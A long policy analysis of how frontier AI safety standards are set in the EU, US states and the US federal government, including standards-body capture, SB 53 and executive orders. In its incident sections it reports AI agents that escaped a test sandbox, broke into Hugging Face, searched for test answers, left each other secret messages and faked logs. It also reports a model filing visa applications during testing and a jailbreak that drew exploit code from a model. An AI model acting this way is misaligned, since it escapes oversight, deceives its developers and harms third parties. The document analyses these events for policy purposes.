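Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every member of the committee, which the Commission says has more than 200 experts. The group sees no reason to think that the people it missed differ from those it found, but consultants, for example, may advertise their committee work more than civil servants do. If the committee had exactly 200 members, 57 would be unconfirmed, and the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere between 39% and 68%.

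The Commission has responded to the count in two different ways. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. It later told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire JTC 21 launched in March 2025. Both statements could be true if some of the independents are consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted separately. Outsiders can't check this because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login.

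The mirror committees may matter more than this headcount, because national bodies cast the votes. Industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

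Civil society has some influence too. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU pays for some of this work, and the consumer organisation ANEC, for example, receives about €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards. But these organisations have no vote, and one expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

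None of this proves capture. In the best-documented dispute, over ISO/IEC 42001, the large companies lost. But the Commission had to step in, and most consensus standards have no public authority checking them.

### The courts and the Ombudsman

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law even though private bodies write them, and that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court ruled that the public interest in free access to the law justified disclosing harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell.

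The Commission reads the second ruling narrowly, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can stay confidential. On this reading, people have no right to read a standard until it is too late to change it. Before then, they can learn about it only through the public enquiry.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in 2025. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that it did not know the experts' affiliations, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It also argued that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own advisory groups would exclude AI companies, whose expertise the committee needs. That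 is a reasonable objection to those rules, but publishing experts' affiliations would not exclude anyone.

In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act.

### The case for private standards

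Mueller and Yoo, legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, know about most of these faults but still think private consensus standards are the best achievable way to govern AI. They draw on the economist Harold Demsetz, who criticised people for rejecting institutions because they fall short of an unachievable ideal. They argue that private standards should be compared with regulation as it exists.

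Some argue that private standards have several advantages over government regulation. Governments struggle to hire experts when companies pay some new AI PhDs as much as $800,000. Regulators may also choose a bad standard that everyone must then follow, whereas voluntary standards can compete. Wi-Fi, for example, beat Bluetooth as the usual way to connect devices to local networks because it was faster and had a longer range, though many people had expected Bluetooth to win. Regulators also learn about new technology late. EU officials spent over a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each AI system would have one purpose, and had to overhaul it after ChatGPT appeared. Finally, a private standard can apply in many countries at once.

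The main difficulty is getting developers to adopt safety standards. A laptop maker needs Wi-Fi to sell laptops, but a developer that ignores a standard for testing dangerous capabilities saves money and may lose no customers. Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards impose costs without an immediate benefit. They expect lawsuits, public anger and above all the threat of regulation to make companies adopt these standards anyway. This could work, since companies sometimes act to head off a law. But officials can only make a credible threat if they can tell a weak standard from a strong one, and Mueller and Yoo doubt that governments have that expertise.

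Their comparison is also uneven, because they judge regulators as they are but standards bodies partly as they could become, with subsidies for poorer participants, rules on conflicts of interest and perhaps a requirement for consensus within each group of stakeholders. They complain that independent experts have no direct way into ISO and IEC as they are now, and that a copy of ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs. Demsetz's warning applies here as well, because a well-designed standards body is also an ideal that doesn't yet exist.

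JTC 21 has tried some of these reforms and is still late. Mueller and Yoo could reply that JTC 21 is a poor test because its standards will have legal force, which attracts more lobbying and scrutiny than a purely voluntary standard would. They could add that legislators have not been quick either, since the AI Act took three years to pass and needed amending two years later. Both replies are fair, but there is still little evidence from AI that private bodies are faster, and the six-year European average counts against that claim.

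Mueller and Yoo also expect companies to keep each other in check, because chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and app makers want different things. That is plausible for AI in general, but in frontier safety a few developers have most of the relevant knowledge, and a strict test would burden all of them. Companies that build products on these developers' models might want stricter tests, but they know less about what to ask for.

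Standards bodies can also write standards too early. In the 1980s ISO designed a set of networking standards in advance, with many governments' backing. The result was too complicated, and it lost to protocols from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which approved designs only after seeing them work. A committee that wrote detailed frontier safety tests today could make the same mistake, because nobody yet knows which tests work best.

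### Best practice before formal standards

The US government has mostly kept to guidance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to managing AI risks within an organisation, and NIST has added a profile for generative AI and a playbook of suggested actions. Mueller and Yoo call the framework "at most, only a first step" because it leaves out much of the technical side, though many Americans treat it as a complete answer to AI governance. In a 2024 plan for its work on international standards, NIST warned that a standard written before the science is ready might be counterproductive or even incoherent.

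Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, wants to develop technical best practice that could later inform formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, followed the prime minister's promise to work towards standards for the most capable systems. AISI argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that dangers now arise earlier, while a model is still in development. It set out the technical practices it considers most urgent and plans to work them out with developers and others, but it is not asking for legal requirements.

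The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) names CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, as a partner. CAISI's full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that both countries also belong to a ten-member network, which completed its first guidance on evaluating AI in July.

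This order of work suits frontier AI better than JTC 21's. AISI has worked with frontier models for three years, often before their release, so it can see whether a practice is effective before anyone puts it into a standard. It can also revise its advice without waiting for a vote.

AISI's weakness is that it depends on the developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that its early access to models has come under threat. Because AISI needs the developers' goodwill, it has a reason to avoid recommending practices they would oppose.

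A formal committee could correct this later, since national bodies would comment and vote on any standard that grew out of AISI's work, but first drafts tend to last. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in European standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a group often starts with an empty page and that those who already have a policy "can set the frame". If AISI and the developers bring a detailed, tested text, they may settle much of the standard before the committee first meets.

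## What happens when the law binds developers to frameworks they write themselves?

A legislature that does not want to wait for a standards committee can use the safety frameworks that companies already write. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, lets each company write its own, and penalises companies that break theirs. California adopted this approach in 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed. The European Union has a related scheme, in which independent experts wrote the text and companies chose whether to sign it.

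### California's SB 53

California first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a study from experts. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state lets companies manage risk in their own way but collects enough information to check on them. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice and took effect on 1 January 2026.

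The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

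A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

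The law deals only with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

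Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury after a theft of model weights. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

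The law also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or a manager, and a large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel. But covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). An engineer in another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

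Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and unlike SB 53 has no whistleblower protections. The largest difference is that a regulator can add detail to the requirements later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the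 act as well as to enforce it.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, it has the same 72-hour deadline but keeps whistleblower protections and adds an annual independent audit, with a redacted report for the public. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the audits start only in 2028 and that penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

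The other two states, California and New York, both considered compulsory outside checks and dropped them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, records that California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of that bill to industry lobbying. In New York, *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence" before the audit rule was removed.

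This is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence of capture. Governor Kathy Hochul's recorded reason for amending the New York act was that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That is a reason to write clearer duties, but it does not explain why the audit requirement was removed. There may also have been a practical objection, since few organisations can yet audit a frontier developer. Illinois dealt with that problem by giving everyone until 2028.

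OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the lobbying against the Illinois bill. OpenAI endorses the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### An incident the law did not reach

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in their isolated test environment, reached the internet and searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

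Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had explained in July why the law might not apply. Nobody was hurt, so the incident could be reportable only under the category for deception, and it had to meet every condition in that category. Outsiders did not yet know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads that exception as covering the whole test, but the wording of the statute supports Arnold and Llerena's reading. They thought the last condition would be hardest to meet, because the break-in did limited damage, far short of mass casualties.

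In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that added more evidence. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. These findings make it much easier to argue that the models deceived their developer, but they came out more than two weeks after the state official had given his view. Arnold and Llerena had pointed to the underlying problem, which is that a developer must report an incident only if it reveals deception and greater risk, yet it often takes a report and an investigation to find that out.

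OpenAI also limited what the investigators could see. Their review covered 18 days from 26 June, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked. The state would have learned even less from a mandatory report, which needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. These reports are also exempt from California's public records law.

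The attorney general has announced an investigation, which may establish whether OpenAI complied with its own framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Outsiders have trouble working out which companies SB 53 covers. CSIS applied the law's compute threshold to estimates by the research group Epoch AI and found only three models above it in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI. None were from Anthropic, yet Anthropic has written a compliance framework for the law. The estimates therefore probably miss some models, and only the developers know how many.

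### What a company gains by promising little

The main objection to these laws is that a company can comply by writing an undemanding framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) acknowledged in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

Suppose one developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model, and another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". If both then release a model without outside testing, the first has broken the law and could pay up to $1 million, while the second probably hasn't broken it. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to choose the vaguer wording when drafting the next version, and most companies already hedged their major promises this way in 2025.

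Changing the framework is also easy. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change, so it could apparently loosen a requirement, release a model under the looser version and tell the public afterwards. It must justify the change, but nobody has to accept the justification.

SB 53 also partly applies to the voluntary documents where OpenAI and Anthropic keep their more ambitious commitments, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company could therefore face a penalty for claiming to follow a voluntary policy that it ignores, but it could still weaken the policy openly.

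A second complaint is that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance. As Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out, enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits should help, but they check whether a company met its own standards, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Better checking also makes ambitious promises riskier, which gives companies another reason to avoid them. Audits would therefore work best alongside a minimum standard that the company does not write.

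New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to set such a minimum through its rules. But it is a financial regulator, and it would need staff who understand frontier models well enough to say what a serious framework contains.

### The EU's code of practice

In California the framework largely defines what a company must do about risk, whereas European law sets duties itself. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are broad, and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI fills in the details. A developer that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties and must demonstrate compliance another way.

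The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts. Work began in September 2024 and the Commission published the final text in July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. The process still took far less time than the six years a European standard takes on average.

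The code's safety chapter requires a company to write a framework, as SB 53 does, but says much more about what must go into it. Signatories define in advance which levels of risk they will accept and do not proceed with a model that exceeds them. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, so a regulator sees the reasoning behind a release. The chapter also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which the American laws leave out. CSIS lists the code's deadlines for reporting incidents:

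| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The five-day deadline does not depend on an injury, so it appears to fit an incident like the Hugging Face break-in much better than California's definition does.

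The code also requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find suitable evaluators. According to CSIS, companies complained that this requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio and others insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for companies that cannot find evaluators could become a large loophole if they do not look very hard, although the AI Office can ask what they did to find one.

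OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

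Developers had better access to the drafting than other participants. They could attend the meetings open to everyone, and they also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the groups. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies enjoyed "structural advantages from early on in the process" and lobbied the Commission to weaken the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. When drafting began, the Commission said developers would have separate workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them, and it promised to share the minutes with other participants.

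That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The drafters were independent experts, and they needed to know what developers could actually do. But the code also affects the people who would bear the risks of these models, and they had no equivalent workshops. The outcome suggests that access let companies influence the code but not control it, since the code kept a weaker version of the requirement for outside evaluation despite their objections.

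### Does disclosure lead to stricter rules?

Defenders of the American laws can accept that the frameworks may be weak and still argue that disclosure should come first. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. A disclosure law is meant to produce the evidence for better rules while companies, which have most of the expertise, decide how to manage the risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

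I think this reply (to speak for the defenders) works only if the law brings out evidence that companies would not have volunteered.

In the Hugging Face case, the useful evidence came from the victim, OpenAI's own statements and investigators OpenAI invited. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The Office of Emergency Services may have learned more from the confidential summaries of internal risk, but outsiders cannot tell.

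The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step, but says California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It also leaves some basic questions open, including how detailed a framework should be.

Since finishing their work on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The state benefits from hiring such people, but few experts can judge a framework, and the companies recruit them too.

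More evidence is due from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing an annual, anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed. If the law's definition of an incident excludes events like the Hugging Face break-in, that report may contain very little. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law by the same date. Newsom's office defends SB 53 as a law "designed to be updated", but the department's task covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers. Changing which incidents companies must report, or how good a framework must be, would take a new bill.

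Arnold and Llerena suggest that such a bill could require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, and to disclose more about models they use only internally. They also suggest letting regulators adjust the reporting rules as they learn more, and investigate when a short report is not enough.

Public disclosure has at least changed some positions. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Wiener told KQED in July that the law was strong, then told Mission Local in September that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. A former OpenAI employee estimated that signing SB 1047 would have moved state policy forward by about two years. That is only one person's guess, but it gives some idea of how much starting with disclosure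 may have delayed state policy.

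## What happens when governments set the safety rules themselves?

State disclosure laws leave developers to write their own safety commitments. A government can instead decide which models are dangerous and when companies may release them. The US federal government started doing this in 2026, mostly without new legislation.

The first argument for having governments write the standards is that they can impose one requirement on every company within their borders. This partly solves the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. If every American developer must wait for the same test, none loses ground to an American rival by taking the test seriously. A government can also stop a release before anyone is hurt, and voters can remove officials who accept too much risk on their behalf.

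Anthropic accepts much of this. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The main attraction of a regulator is its power to block a release, but opponents worry most about who would end up controlling that power. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulated firms would shape a central AI regulator's rules to suit their business, often without any corruption, and that capture by industry is only one of the dangers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

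### The June executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details.

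The scheme is formally voluntary, and one clause says it cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. It is also narrow because its benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would apparently not qualify. Even so, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that the order creates the government benchmark a mandatory regime would need to determine when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

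An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days of access. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, some industry officials pushed to cut this to 14 days. The final order reduced it to 30, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also reported. The reduction is some evidence of industry influence, although the companies that wanted 14 days did not get them. The order gives no technical reason for 30 days, so outsiders can't tell whether that is long enough to test a model properly.

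### How the government withdrew Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad (Kahn, Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

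The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it then tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own, much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the government withdrew a product worldwide over something other products could already do. American export controls also cannot recall a Chinese model, so even a national regulator that acts firmly has limited reach.

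This account comes from Anthropic, the company under restriction, which had a strong interest in making the problem look small. But Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

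The government's action was reasonably defensible. Officials had a report from a serious company about a model that had been public for three days, and waiting for certainty could have been much worse if the report had described a major failure. They also reversed the decision within three weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* nevertheless called the decision entirely arbitrary, because the government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Because the administration was already in a bitter legal dispute with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell how far safety had motivated the decision. With a published threshold, the government could have pointed to a rule that applied to everyone.

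No such threshold existed for jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same thing. After the government's forceful intervention, companies are therefore writing the standard that officials may use next time.

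### Does this amount to licensing?

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited launch. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. He says companies now face a secret framework, government approval of launches, and the example of what happened to Anthropic. Conner thinks any president with this power could abuse it, for example by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election.

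Conner's think tank leans left, but people on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the program as involuntary preapproval in practice. ICLE, a research centre, approved of the order's refusal to mandate licensing, but its *White House AI Order Gets Security Right* (2026) warned on the day of signing that the review process could still become gatekeeping that favours established firms.

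The weak point in this argument is that nobody knows whether the government would punish a company for refusing a request under the framework, since none is known to have refused. OpenAI may have thought a limited launch was sensible, but a company deciding whether to refuse would surely think about Fable 5.

An ordinary licence also gives the applicant protections, such as published criteria, a deadline, reasons for refusal and a right of appeal. The June order expressly creates no right that a company can enforce against the government, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not sue under the order to end the review.

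The legal basis is shaky too. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. Export controls are an existing power, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls them a strained fit. Under the "deemed export" theory, letting a foreigner in the United States see controlled technology can count as exporting it. But a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone does not count as a release of technology. Controls on model weights would have been a more natural route, but in May 2025 the same administration had rescinded the rule that would have created them.

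According to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights anyone can download. A regulator that can bind developers of closed models but not those of open-weight ones would lose some of its advantage over a voluntary standard.

### Who has read the testing framework

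The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September the government released 132 pages of records after the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The government later declined to hand over key documents, despite its September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

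In his October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that the public does not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last point matters for Britain's AISI, which depends on developers for early access to their models.

It makes sense for the NSA to keep its test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass published ones and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government. This reasoning doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. Without helping any attacker, officials could publish how long a review may take, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it. The secrecy also weakens one of the main arguments for having government set the standards, because voters can't judge officials on a standard they aren't allowed to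 read.

The largest companies know more than the public does. Officials showed a draft to selected firms, which proposed changes, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House is keeping the text private, so these firms now essentially rely on memory. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely excluded open-source developers. A small developer might therefore have to prepare for a test whose terms its biggest competitors helped edit.

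### Evidence on capture

Research on other regulators gives reason to take this seriously. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper on the evidence that public comments bring to regulators, cites two earlier studies. In one, *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments with what US agencies did in more than 30 rules between 1994 and 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but did not do the same for other commenters. The researchers could measure this because the drafts, comments and final rules were all public, but nobody can repeat the comparison for the August framework.

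The second study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), deals with AI directly. The researchers interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about what capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They most often mentioned these channels of influence:

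| Channel | Interviews mentioning it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through companies' status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These numbers show what a small group of experts noticed or worried about, not how often each channel changed a policy. An expert who didn't mention the media may have been thinking about something else. It still matters that agenda-setting came first, because a ban on gifts or a register of lobbying meetings would do little about a company that persuades officials to concentrate on one kind of risk. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding and better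 access for civil society.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI may be especially vulnerable to regulatory capture because innovation is rapid, companies know far more than regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. It adds that large companies often promote their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply. A strict rule can therefore still be a result of capture.

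The events of 2026 only partly fit this picture of regulatory capture. Companies edited the framework and won a shorter review, but the government also withdrew Anthropic's newest models three days after their launch, which a captured government would be unlikely to do. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation. Companies may be able to influence an administration's written policy without being able to predict its actions.

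### An order to report incidents

On 29 September the White House presented its accord with developers as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, but ten days later it imposed an obligation.

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing, 19 in August and one in May. The department had processed none. The next day, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said all AI companies must report and fix such incidents, and called this a national security obligation. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the story in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic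 disclosure*, noted that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

The mandate has one clear advantage over California's law, which is that it apparently covers unauthorised use of other people's systems even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in showed that California's law could miss such events. But without more detailed legal provisions, a company that hid an incident would not know what penalties it risked, and one that wanted to comply might not know which minor events to report. The task force may still fill these gaps, since it began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

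### Are regulators too slow?

The American record for 2026 doesn't support the simple form of a common argument against government standards, that officials can't keep up with AI.

| Government action | Starting point | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 | Model released, 9 June | 12 June | 3 days |
| Removal of those controls | Controls imposed, 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |
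| Clearance of GPT-5.6 | Limited launch, 26 June | 8 July | 12 days |
| Testing framework | Executive order, 2 June | 1 August | 60 days |
| Incident-reporting mandate | Anthropic's disclosure, 8 October | 9 October | 1 day |

The order also set a deadline of 2 July for a clearinghouse to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities, but the White House did not announce the group until mid-July, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That delay of up to two weeks is still very short compared with the years that European standards take.

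However, most of these actions were decisions about particular companies, which are quicker to make than rules. The only full testing standard on the list took 60 days, and officials wrote it without releasing a draft, holding a comment period or publishing the text. The mandate on incidents took a day and carried no penalties. A government can evidently act within days if it skips the steps that let others check its work. It is unclear whether it can write a public, enforceable standard nearly as fast, and the EU's record with the AI Act is not encouraging.

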